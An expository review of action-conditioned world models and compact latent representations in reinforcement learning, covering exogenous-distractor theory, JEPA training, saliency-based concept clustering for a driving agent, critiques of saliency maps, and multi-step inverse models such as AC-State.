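# Compact representations that track an agent's actions, and the world models built on them

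## What it means for a representation to track an agent's actions

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given what an agent does in it. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare the predicted results of different actions before choosing one. A camera image contains tens of thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to any decision. Many world models therefore compress each image into a short vector and predict how that vector changes, which means they cannot predict anything the compression discards.

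A wheeled robot in a living room where a television is playing can illustrate the main terms. The state is the full condition of the room at one moment, including whatever is out of view. The robot receives only an observation, here a single camera image. A network called the encoder compresses the image into a short vector, the latent. An action is a motor command such as "roll forward", and a policy is the rule that picks an action based on the robot's observations and task. A dynamics model, or forward model, predicts the next latent from the current one and, usually, the action. A rollout is the chain of predictions the model makes when it takes its own outputs as its next inputs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the name "world model" both to passive predictors, which learn regularities from observations alone, and to action-conditioned models.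 Only an action-conditioned model can predict what would happen if the robot rolled forward.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a simple version of this arrangement for a car-racing game. Their encoder reduced each frame to a latent of 32 numbers. A second network predicted the next latent from the current latent, the action and its own memory of earlier frames. A linear policy with 867 parameters controlled steering, acceleration and braking. The policy averaged 632 points and wobbled through corners when given only the encoder's output, but averaged 906 when also given the predictor's memory, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. A policy this small can drive well only if the representation already contains nearly everything that driving depends on.

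### Two meanings of "sensitive to actions"

People call features action-relevant or action-sensitive in two senses that are easy to confuse. A feature is sensitive to action choice if the agent's decision depends on it, and sensitive to action effects if the agent's actions change it. Features of the second kind are also called controllable features.

The things an agent's actions change can differ from the things that should affect its choice of action. A red traffic light affects whether a driver brakes, but braking doesn't change the light. Similarly, if the charging dock in the living room has a red lamp that comes on when the dock is out of order, the robot should go elsewhere when the lamp is lit, but no motor command will switch it off. The robot's wheels leave tracks in the carpet, which its actions change but no sensible decision takes into account. The robot's own position changes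 with its actions and matters to its decisions, while the television picture does neither.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) made the first sense precise in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*. They drew the environment as a graph with arrows between state variables, actions and reward, and kept only the state variables from which some path of arrows leads to the reward. In their worked example, two variables survive, and one of them has no arrow from the action. That variable acts like a traffic light, which they also use as an illustration, noting that a pedestrian deciding when to cross needs only one binary variable from an entire image.

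Their definition concerns what a good decision would depend on. Another approach, used in a 2022 driving experiment, is to identify what a particular trained agent actually responds to, which may include things it would do better to ignore.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) similarly divided the sources of change in an agent's view into things it controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (a car with another driver), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (leaves in a breeze). They wanted features that covered the first two, but they trained them with an inverse model, a network that predicts the action from the latents before and after it. It is not obvious why that training signal would preserve information about another driver's car or a red light. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation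 Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that objectives of this family can lose information the best policy needs.

### What "unsupervised" covers

Nearly all the work on these representations is called unsupervised or self-supervised. These terms mean that nobody labelled the images with concepts, such as which pixels are the robot or whether the lamp was red. The learner usually has data besides the images. Ha and Schmidhuber called their training unsupervised, but they used 10,000 random drives with every action recorded. Huang and colleagues used rewards as well as actions.

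The common middle grade of data is a log of images and actions without rewards. A robot can collect such a log easily because it can save its own motor commands. Most video of people and animals has no record of actions, so a model has to infer a latent action, a code that stands in for the missing action, from two successive frames. This is a much weaker starting point because the code could include anything that changes between the frames, such as the picture on a television.

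The agent's behavior during data collection also matters, though people don't usually count it as supervision. A model can learn very different things about actions from logs of random and expert driving, even if the logs have the same format.

### The exogenous block model

A feature that evolves independently of the agent's actions is exogenous. The standard formal setting for separating exogenous features from controllable ones comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. In the notation of a later paper, *CF-JEPA* by Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), the state $s$ has a controllable part $s_c$ and an uncontrollable part $s_u$, and the probability of moving to a new state $s'$ after action $a$ is a product:

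$$T(s' \mid s, a) = T_u(s_u' \mid s_u)\; T_c(s_c' \mid s_c, a).$$

The next television frame depends on the present frame, and the robot's next position depends on its present position and its motor command. The action appears only in $T_c$, and neither part appears in the other's factor, so the television and the robot do not affect each other. The camera records both in a single image, $x = q(s_c, s_u)$. The word "block" refers to a further assumption that no two different states can produce the same image, so in principle both parts can always be recovered from one image. This assumption fails for a robot whose remaining battery charge is invisible to its camera.

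These assumptions reduce how much an agent has to explore. If the robot can occupy 100 places on the floor and the television can show 1,000 pictures, the room has 100,000 states, but an agent that has learned to separate the robot's position from the television's picture needs to explore only 100. Efroni and colleagues proved that when the controllable part of an environment behaves almost deterministically, the amount of data their algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of controllable states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones.

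The model fits badly when an exogenous process alters the controllable part, as when a dog wanders through the room and knocks the robot sideways. The product then no longer holds. An earlier factorisation in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) allowed such influence, and *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that the block version is stricter.

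The red light causes a different problem. It exerts no force on the car, so the transitions still factor. But Efroni and colleagues also assume that the exogenous part has no bearing on the agent's task, and the light does affect the task. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for control with visual distractors, defines the non-exogenous part as everything the agent can control. For driving, however, it includes all vehicles, agents and obstacles in that part, leaving only the background scenery as exogenous. Since a driver doesn't control the other vehicles, this classification makes sense only if "controllable" means "relevant", which is the first sense of action sensitivity.

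Part of the state can be controllable without being predictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a maze containing a television and an action that changes the channel at random. The channel depends on the agent's actions, so it belongs in $s_c$, even though the agent cannot predict which one will come up.

### Three ways to train a latent

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder by reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, produces a reconstruction of the frame from the latent, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original. This keeps a lot of information in the latent, but the loss is summed over pixels, so a large, bright television affects it more than a small lamp does.

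Contrastive training drops the decoder and trains a network to distinguish genuine examples from false ones. Efroni and colleagues describe a version that takes an image, an action and a second image, and classifies whether the second image really followed the first or came from elsewhere in the data. For the network to do this well, the latent must contain whatever distinguishes the two cases. In their example of an agent walking past a pond, that includes the positions of the ducks. Two identical steps along the path look different because the ducks have moved, so the method ends up with a separate state for every arrangement of ducks, and a television showing a film would have the same effect.

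The newest family of methods, usually called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), predicts future latents without reconstructing pixels. The encoder turns the present image into $z_t$ and the next image into $z_{t+1}$. The predictor uses $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ to compute $\hat z_{t+1}$, and training reduces the squared distance $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$. This approach is attractive because the encoder does best by leaving out white noise on a television, which is impossible to predict.

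The weakness is that the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the predictor can reach zero loss even though the latent contains no information about the image. This failure is called collapse. Earlier systems avoided it by using a frozen encoder from another project or by adding extra loss terms and training tricks.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, got the remedy down to one extra term:

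$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

SIGReg penalises the batch of latents $Z$ for departing from an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. The latents have 192 dimensions, and it is hard to test the shape of a cloud in that many dimensions. SIGReg therefore projects them onto 1,024 random directions and applies a standard statistical test for the bell shape to each one-dimensional projection. A theorem of Cramér and Wold guarantees that if every possible projection matches the Gaussian's, the whole distribution does too. Testing 1,024 random directions approximates testing them all. If the encoder collapses, every projection is a single spike and the penalty is large.

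The model has about 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. To plan, it encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final latent is close to the goal's. On Push-T, where the task is to push a block into place, its success rate was 18% higher than that of the previous end-to-end JEPA, and it planned up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pretrained image encoder. It did worse than both on Two-Room, the simplest environment tested. Maes and colleagues suggest that an environment that varies in so few ways cannot naturally fill a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

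Requiring the latents to form a Gaussian cloud also doesn't determine what information they carry. When Byrd and colleagues added two coloured rectangles at the edges of the Push-T images, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 0.96 to 0.01. On another task, with a two-jointed arm, a decoder trained afterwards on the latents could no longer recover the arm. Byrd and colleagues call this collapse too, though it differs from the textbook case because SIGReg rewards variety in the latents, which irrelevant objects can presumably provide as well as the robot can.

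### Why images alone do not fix the coordinates

If a latent avoids all of these problems and contains both the robot's position and the television's brightness, we would still like each to have its own coordinate. A latent is disentangled if each coordinate, or block of coordinates, represents one underlying factor. For some years, researchers hoped to obtain such latents from images alone.

Let $z_1$ be the robot's position along one wall and $z_2$ the television's brightness, scaled so that each follows a standard bell curve, and suppose they are independent. Now rotate by 45 degrees:

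$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new coordinate mixes position with brightness, but the two still have variance 1, and they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian with covariance $(1-1)/2 = 0$. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so even unlimited images give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

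Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Gaussians are the easiest case. With uniform factors, one can transform each into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians together, and then reverse the first step.

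The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that helps a learning method find the right answer. Locatello and colleagues looked for this effect by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven data sets. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without the true labels. This is fairly strong evidence against the methods of the time, which were all variants of one architecture. It does not apply to methods that are given more information than separate images.

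Actions are one such addition. When the robot rolls forward, only $z_1$ changes in the original description, whereas both coordinates change in the rotated one. A learner with the action log can therefore tell the descriptions apart if its training objective favors descriptions in which each action changes few coordinates. LeWorldModel has the action log, but its objective has no such preference. If all its latents are rotated and the predictor rotates its outputs to match, the squared distances and the round Gaussian cloud stay the same, so the objective doesn't give any individual coordinate a meaning. Even an objective with this preference doesn't favor axes parallel to the walls if the robot can roll in any direction across the floor. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the objective determine it up to some stated harmless change, such as a relabelling. Further theorems are needed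 to determine which assumptions about actions make a quantity identifiable.

More basically, a representation may also need actions to tell states apart. Rakelly and colleagues built a four-state world in which two states lead to the same pair of successors with equal probability when the agent acts at random, but the same action has opposite results in the two. A latent trained to predict the future without the action can merge these two states without predicting any worse, but the best policy has to treat them differently. Planning with the merged latent earned half the achievable reward.

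### What would count as a controllable world model

A model can make the same predictions from a rotated latent as from the original, so it can respond perfectly to actions even when the latent's coordinates have no meaning a person could name. Controllability is separate from interpretability and needs its own test.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition, which compares the outcomes of two commands, $\mathrm{do}(a)$ and $\mathrm{do}(a')$, given the same history. Here "do" marks an action imposed from outside. Where the real outcomes differ, the predicted outcomes should differ too, and the predicted difference must match what happens in real transitions kept out of training. A prediction that merely changes with the command does not qualify. For example, a model that predicts that a television will brighten whenever the robot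 rolls forward is wrong, because rolling forward has no effect on the television's brightness.

A predictor trained on recorded actions can still get the effects of those actions wrong. Suppose a robot's operator drove it forward only when the floor was dry, and its camera cannot detect moisture. In the log, driving forward always coincides with good grip, so the model will predict that the robot can cross a wet floor without slipping. Wang and colleagues note more generally that unobserved conditions may influence both the choice of action and the outcome.

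The definition does not cover strict counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular past occasion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) observes that two models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about these counterfactuals. Much of the robotics literature uses "counterfactual" loosely, to mean what another action would do from the current state.

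Expert data brings a difficulty of its own, which Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, put into a formula. They score a model by how much its error shrinks when it sees the action:

$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid s)) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot \mid s,a))\,\big].$$

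Here $p$ is the true distribution of next states, $\hat p$ is the model's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. A model that ignores the action scores zero. The score provably cannot exceed the mutual information between action and next state, given the current state, under the same distribution of states and actions. If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, this mutual information is zero, and a model of any size can fit the data by predicting the result of the expert's action, whatever action it is given. A model trained on such data could still predict the effects of other actions correctly, but fitting the data does not require it to. In simulated manipulation, 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes chosen to reveal the effects of actions gave as much control over the robot's gripper as 300,000 expert episodes.

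A world model can predict states accurately and still get the effects of actions wrong. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) measure this error by changing an action slightly and comparing the true change in outcome, $\Delta$, with the predicted change, $\hat\Delta$. Their score is $\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\| / \|\Delta\|$, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a model that ignores the action. They retrained the dynamics part of an existing world model on expert demonstrations, and again on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two versions predicted the state about equally well, but the one trained with noise predicted the effect of changed actions about 16% better for pushing a cube and 48% better for inserting a peg. The sizes of these improvements are provisional because they come from two tasks and 50 trajectories.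 The measurement also requires returning the environment to exactly the same starting state for each alternative action, so for now it works only in simulators.

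## A driving model conditioned on clusters of image regions the agent responds to

World models are least reliable in situations that rarely or never occurred in their training data, such as a car standing just ahead of the driver. Ketz and Pilly (2022), in *Concept-Modulated Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Generalization*, tried to make a model more useful in such cases by giving it an extra description of each camera image, called a concept representation. They found the image regions that influenced a driving agent's decisions and grouped them by visual similarity, without labels. The concepts are therefore meant to be sensitive to action choice, but no step of the method checks whether the agent's actions change them.

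The underlying system is close to Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model. A variational autoencoder, trained by reconstruction with a penalty that keeps the latents near a standard bell curve, compresses each image into 64 numbers. A mixture density network then predicts the next latent as a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)=\sum_i \Pi_i(x_t)\,N\big(\mu_i(x_t),\sigma_i(x_t)\big).$$

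Here $x_t$ combines the action with the network's memory of the latents so far, and the $\Pi_i$ are the weights. With several curves, the model can represent distinct futures, such as the car ahead pulling away or staying put. The network also predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended. A small controller picks one of nine driving actions from the latent. The concepts go only into the dynamics model, so they can affect the driving only by changing the imagined drives on which the controller practises.

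### From saliency to a concept vector

Saliency measures how much each part of an image affects a network's output. Ketz and Pilly's version resembles one that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, devised for game-playing agents. It blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the agent on the blurred frame and compares the outputs. If $\pi(I)$ is the list of raw scores the agent gives its actions for image $I$, and $I'$ is the blurred image, the saliency of the patch is

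$$S=\tfrac12\,\|\pi(I)-\pi(I')\|^2.$$

Suppose the agent scores "brake" at 2 and "accelerate" at 1, and blurring the car ahead lowers the "brake" score to 1 but leaves the "accelerate" score unchanged. The saliency is then $\tfrac12(1^2+0^2)=0.5$. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency at every fifth pixel and interpolated between them.

Ketz and Pilly next standardise the saliency values within each frame and set to zero every pixel less than two standard deviations above the mean. They then discard any connected patch of remaining pixels that covers less than 1% of the image. This could easily remove a distant traffic light, even if the agent responds strongly to it.

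The two-standard-deviation cutoff can remove large objects. Suppose the agent responds equally, with saliency 1, to a fraction $p$ of the pixels and not at all to the rest. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the cutoff keeps the salient pixels only if $1 \ge p+2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or $p\le 1/5$. It would entirely remove a lorry that filled a quarter of the frame with uniform saliency. Real saliency is patchy, so the cutoff would probably keep some of the lorry.

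Each surviving patch keeps its position in the image, and a uniform background replaces everything else. The encoder turns this mostly blank image into a latent. The k-means algorithm then sorts the latents into 10 clusters by alternately assigning each latent to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its members. Ketz and Pilly chose 10 by loosely applying the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters brings little further improvement. They acknowledge that they hardly explored how the number of clusters affects performance.

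To describe a frame during driving, the system encodes the whole frame, measures the distance $d_i$ from its latent to each center, and rescales the distances so that the nearest cluster gets 1 and the furthest gets 0. The simplest formula that does this is

$$c_i = 1-\frac{d_i-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}.$$

With three clusters at distances 2, 4 and 6, the concept vector is $(1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$. The actual vector has ten entries. The dynamics model takes it as input along with the latent and the action.

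### Two driving experiments

Ketz and Pilly compared three controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the car had to travel between set points in a town. The model-free controller trained for 100,000 steps in the simulator. The other two started from its weights and trained for another million steps, one in a world model with concepts and the other in a world model without them.

In general driving, a million imagined steps produced no measurable improvement, with or without concepts. The three did not clearly differ in distance to the goal or in total reward, either at the five starting points used in training or at five new ones.

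The second experiment concerned one specific failure, in which a car stands in front of the agent's car for about five seconds at the start of the drive, closer than in any of the original data. Ketz and Pilly recorded one example at each of the five training starting points, with the obstacle 10 m ahead, and used these recordings only to start the imagined drives. The controller that then practised in the concept-conditioned model avoided the obstacle more often than the other two, even at the five starting points for which it had no example. When they moved the obstacle to 5 m, a distance absent from all the data, this controller kept its advantage only at the starting points that had an example at 10 m. At the others, the three controllers did about equally well.

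Each type of agent's success rate comes from 75 episodes, with five episodes at each of five starting points for each of three training runs. The episodes aren't independent, because each trained controller produced 25 of them, so one lucky training run could account for a good part of a gap between agents. Even if they were independent, a success rate of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. Only the gap between the two world-model agents is informative about concepts, because the model-free agent got no practice with the obstacle.

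The test also measured success only by whether the car avoided the collision, so a car that never set off would have scored perfectly. Ketz and Pilly give no measure of progress towards the destination in this test. The controller could have scored better because it learned to wait for the obstacle to leave, which is sensible, or because it became too cautious in general.

### What ten extra numbers can add

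The concept vector is computed from the latent, which the dynamics model already has. Writing it as $c(z_t)$,

$$P\big(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t,c(z_t)\big)=P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

So the vector adds no information about the scene that the latent lacks. Given enough data and a large enough network, a model without concepts could predict just as well. But the vector can still make learning easier by supplying a summary that the network would otherwise need many examples to work out, which is a plausible benefit with 100,000 frames of driving.

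The architecture suggests one way that conditioning on the clusters might help. As Ketz and Pilly describe the network, the action enters after the memory, at a single linear layer, so changing the action shifts the center $\mu_i$ of each bell curve by a fixed amount, whatever the scene. To predict different effects from braking on an open road and braking behind a parked car, the network has to change the weights $\Pi_i$ to favor different curves. A signal that sorts scenes into rough types could help it do that, though nobody has checked whether it does.

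The rescaling discards the absolute distances, which are useful. Distances of 2, 4 and 6 give $(1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, but so do distances of 102, 104 and 106. The nearest cluster always gets a 1, even if the scene resembles none of the clusters, so the vector cannot indicate that a scene is unfamiliar. This limitation is especially important because the method was meant to handle unfamiliar scenes.

Another problem is that the cluster centers come from isolated patches on blank backgrounds, whereas the frames compared with them are complete. The autoencoder learned from complete frames, so it isn't obvious where in the latent space it puts a mostly blank picture. If all ten centers lie far from every real frame, rescaling the distances to the range from 0 to 1 will magnify small and possibly meaningless differences. A frame containing two important objects also contributes two patches to the clustering,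 possibly in different clusters, but the complete frame has only one position in the latent space.

Ketz and Pilly interpreted four of the clusters as normal driving, crossing the center line, an oncoming obstacle and encroaching on the left lane, after looking at five samples from each. The names cover both things the agent controls and things it doesn't. Ketz and Pilly did not edit an entry of the concept vector to see whether the imagined drive changed to match the entry's name.

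A comparison with clusters made from ordinary, unfiltered frames and a measure of prediction error would have helped most. The paper leaves the comparison to future work, and without it, the advantage at 10 m might come from clustering of any kind rather than from the agent's saliency. The paper also lists better predictive accuracy among its contributions, but it reports only how well the controllers drove, not the prediction error of either world model.

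Driving performance is poor evidence of a world model's accuracy. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents that learn partly inside a world model, froze the five models, and trained a new policy from scratch within each. In four of the five cases, the new policy scored at least 29 points below the original agent, on a scale from −21 to 21, and the frozen models produced balls that vanished or reversed direction for no reason. The original agents had succeeded at least partly because fresh experience kept correcting their models. Ketz and Pilly's controllers trained in a frozen model, so their success is somewhat better evidence about the model. But they started from weights trained in the simulator and needed to learn only one new behaviour, which they might have learned well enough from an inaccurate model.

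### What saliency reveals about an agent

The method assumes that saliency picks out what matters to the agent's decisions, and an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues gives some direct support for this. They added a few "hint" pixels encoding an expert's chosen action to game frames, then trained agents to imitate the expert. These agents played as well as control agents whose hint pixels were random, but saliency maps showed that the agents with real hints were responding to them. Of 31 students surveyed, 35.5% picked the control agent as more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterward.

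However, the formula can assign high saliency to a region even when blurring it doesn't change the agent's action probabilities. In the earlier example, the agent scores braking at 2 and accelerating at 1. If blurring a patch of sky raised both scores by 1, the saliency would be $\tfrac12(1^2+1^2)=1$, twice that of the car ahead. But the probability of each action would not change, because those probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

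Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found a similar fault in chess, where the method highlighted a queen that played no part in the move but whose removal changed the value of the whole position. Their alternative, SARFA, scores part of the input highly only if perturbing it changes the relative value of the chosen action and leaves the relative values of the other actions mostly unchanged. In a test with forty chess players, the players solved 56.67% of puzzles without a map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps and 40.84% with Greydanus-style maps.

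Tests without human judges show the same problem. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the weights of an agent's final layer with random ones, which should drastically change any faithful saliency map. Greydanus-style maps changed little. They became far more sensitive to the final layer when Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action. This is an easy fix that a driving system could also adopt. No method did best on every test, and the ranking depended on whether the test covered pixels with black or random noise.

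The best-known critique is about how saliency maps are interpreted. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behavior that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps, and found that only three came with any further experimental evidence. They tested some similar claims by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a gap in the wall is often highly salient, which suggests that the agent aims for gaps. When they moved the gap sideways, the saliency did not reliably follow it.

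Atrey and colleagues' results for Amidar, a maze game with enemies, are closer to the driving case. When they watched the saliency maps, nearby enemies seemed more salient than distant ones. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or further made almost no difference. They also altered the displayed score in several ways, which harmed the agent's play to different degrees, although the score's saliency followed a similar pattern over time in each case. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

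This critique only partly applies to Ketz and Pilly, because they mainly use saliency as a filter, and a filter can work even if nobody can explain why a region passes it. The blur test does establish that a region affects the agent's output in that frame, though blurring produces images unlike any the agent trained on. The critique applies fully to the cluster names. "An oncoming obstacle" is the same sort of claim as "nearby enemies", and one could test it the same way, by moving the obstacle in the simulator and observing the concept vector.

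Saliency looks more useful in later work that ties it to behavior. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up saliency over each object in a game and compared agents trained by four algorithms. In Breakout, agents trained by two of the algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for the other two. Changing the color of the bricks made the brick-focused agents fail almost completely but did not harm the others, and changing the score display or the wall harmed none of them. Saliency thus predicted which agents the color change would harm, the kind of prediction that Atrey and colleagues had found missing.

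Concepts built from an agent's own responses may include objects that don't affect its reward. In the same study, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that earned no reward, and trained agents still responded to it and sometimes played it. Clusters built from those agents' saliency would presumably include that ball. The study's approach also needs someone to specify the objects in advance, which unsupervised concepts are supposed to make unnecessary.

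### Letting saliency decide what the latent keeps

A concept vector computed from the latent can't restore lost information, but saliency can instead be used earlier, while the encoder is learning what to keep. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) does this with DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent trained partly by reconstruction. The method computes how sensitive the policy is to each pixel, averages this sensitivity over each object found by a pretrained segmentation model, and gives more weight to reconstruction errors on objects with higher averages. A tenth of the weight is spread uniformly across the image, so that the model still learns about the rest of the image when the early policy is bad. The method also adds a penalty, the "action head", that discourages the image encoder from storing the previous action, which the model receives anyway.

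The hardest test placed a simulated running animal in front of a background that switched among 2,500 colored grids, depending on the agent's last action and the time. Because the agent's actions change this background, a method that keeps everything controllable would keep it, even though it is irrelevant to running. DreamerV3 reproduced the background very well but lost track of the animal. The scores below are averages over three runs.

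| Additions to DreamerV3 | Ordinary background | Background set by actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 521 | 158 |
| Action head only | 674 | 324 |
| Saliency per pixel only | 418 | 379 |
| Saliency per pixel, with action head | 742 | 188 |
| Saliency per object only | 654 | 231 |
| Saliency per object, with action head | 712 | 383 |

Only the full method does well in both columns. But the action head alone, which uses no saliency, accounts for most of the improvement on the difficult background. Adding the head to per-pixel saliency halves the score on that background, which is hard to explain. Each variant was run only three times, so I read the table as modest support for saliency averaged over objects.

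Human-chosen concepts give an idea of what better concepts might achieve. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) routes a world model's predictions through a bottleneck trained to match labelled concepts. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, the model recognised the concepts with 91.9% accuracy and adapted to changed tasks more efficiently than the same architecture without labels. The bottleneck is also a stronger intervention than Ketz and Pilly's, because their dynamics model could rely on the latent without using the concept vector. The dissertation leaves discovering concepts without labels to future work.

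Lu and colleagues went further and specified one concept by hand, the Pong ball, adding a penalty for reconstructing it badly. Policies trained on images from the resulting frozen models improved by 6 to 12 points in four of the five architectures, though they stayed far from the maximum score. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because they chose the strength of the penalty by the same kind of test. The fifth model, STORM, stayed at the minimum score of −21. Its main fault was responding poorly to the player's actions, which a sharper picture of the ball does not correct.

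## Keeping only what reveals which action was taken

Saliency can guide an encoder only when there is already a policy whose responses one can measure. An inverse model, which predicts the action from the latents before and after it, needs neither a policy nor a reward, just a log of images and actions. If the robot has a fixed list of actions, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inv}}=-\log P\big(a_t\mid f(x_t),f(x_{t+1})\big),$$

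where $f$ is the encoder, $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, and $P$ is the probability the inverse model gives to the robot's actual action.

In the living room, the robot's positions before and after a step show which way it rolled, and the television picture adds nothing. In the exogenous block model, this follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi(a\mid s_c)$ be the probability that the robot chose action $a$ while collecting the log. Then

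$$P(a\mid x,x')=\frac{T_c(s_c'\mid s_c,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_c)}{\sum_{b}T_c(s_c'\mid s_c,b)\,\pi(b\mid s_c)}.$$

The television's factor $T_u$ multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels. An encoder that discards the television can therefore predict actions as well as one that keeps it, but no better. Removing the television thus requires something besides the inverse loss.

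The cancellation also requires that the robot's choice of actions during data collection did not depend on the television. If an operator stopped the robot whenever a film came on, the picture on the screen would help predict the action, so training would tend to keep it in the representation.

### Why one step is too few

Suppose the robot moves along a long line of numbered places, one place left or right at each step, and the latent contains only the remainder when the place number is divided by 3. Moving right takes the remainder from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0, while moving left does the reverse. The remainders before and after a step therefore always reveal the direction, and the inverse model makes no errors. But places 0, 3, 6 and so on all have the same latent, so the robot can't distinguish a goal three places away from its current place. Pressure towards a small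 latent makes this worse, because three codes need fewer bits than one for each place. A forward model's prediction error doesn't reveal the problem either, since the current remainder and the action fully determine the next remainder.

Predicting the first action of a longer journey does detect it. Suppose the robot starts at 0 and takes four random steps. It can reach +4 only by going right every time, so the chance that its first step was right is 1. To reach −2 it must go right once and left three times, and the step to the right is equally likely to be any of the four, so the chance is 1/4. Both places have remainder 1, so if a latent merges them, the inverse model must give the same answer for both. Two of the five equally likely routes to these places begin with a step to the right, so the best single answer is 2/5. That is wrong for both places, so separating them reduces the loss.

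The number of steps needed depends on the size of the environment. Remainders after division by 5 pass every test of up to four steps, because no two places the robot could have reached in the same number of steps share a remainder.

### AC-State

In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues built an algorithm, AC-State, on this idea. Its loss is

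$$-\log P\big(a_t\mid f(x_t),f(x_{t+k});k\big),$$

with $k$ drawn at random between 1 and a maximum horizon $K$. The inverse model predicts only the first action, not the whole sequence.

AC-State adds a bottleneck to remove the television. It passes the encoder's output through a noisy channel, with a penalty on how much information about the image gets through, and then replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. In the theory, the bottleneck selects the encoder that uses the fewest codes among the encoders that minimise the inverse loss. Without it, an encoder that copied the image would do just as well on that loss.

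The television cancels out over $k$ steps just as it does over one, so the controllable state is sufficient for the best possible prediction. Merging two different controllable states makes some prediction worse, which can be proved by induction on the number of steps. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the smallest optimal encoder should therefore recover the controllable state exactly, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the codes. The controllable state includes anything that affects the robot's movement, such as a wall, but not the color of a block it has to fetch.

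The assumptions are strong. The number of controllable states must be finite, and an action must always have the same result in the same state. The robot must be able to reach any state from any other within $D$ steps, which excludes irreversible accidents such as falling down the stairs. The policy that collects the data must try every action in every state and ignore everything exogenous. Choosing actions at random satisfies the last requirement, though it may take far too long to visit every state.

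In the main experiment, a real robot arm moved at random among nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 samples. Flashing lights, bobbing toy birds and a television playing a video at double speed surrounded the arm. The table shows how often a probe recovered the arm's position from the latent, and how much the transitions between latents differed from the real ones.

| Training method | Position recovered | Error in transitions |
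|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the image | 20.82% | 82.2% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |

Both inverse models discarded the television. The one-step model's errors came from merging the three positions in the middle row, much as the remainders merge places on the line. Lamb and colleagues had predicted this from the grid's layout, and the match is impressive, though a grid of nine positions is a small test.

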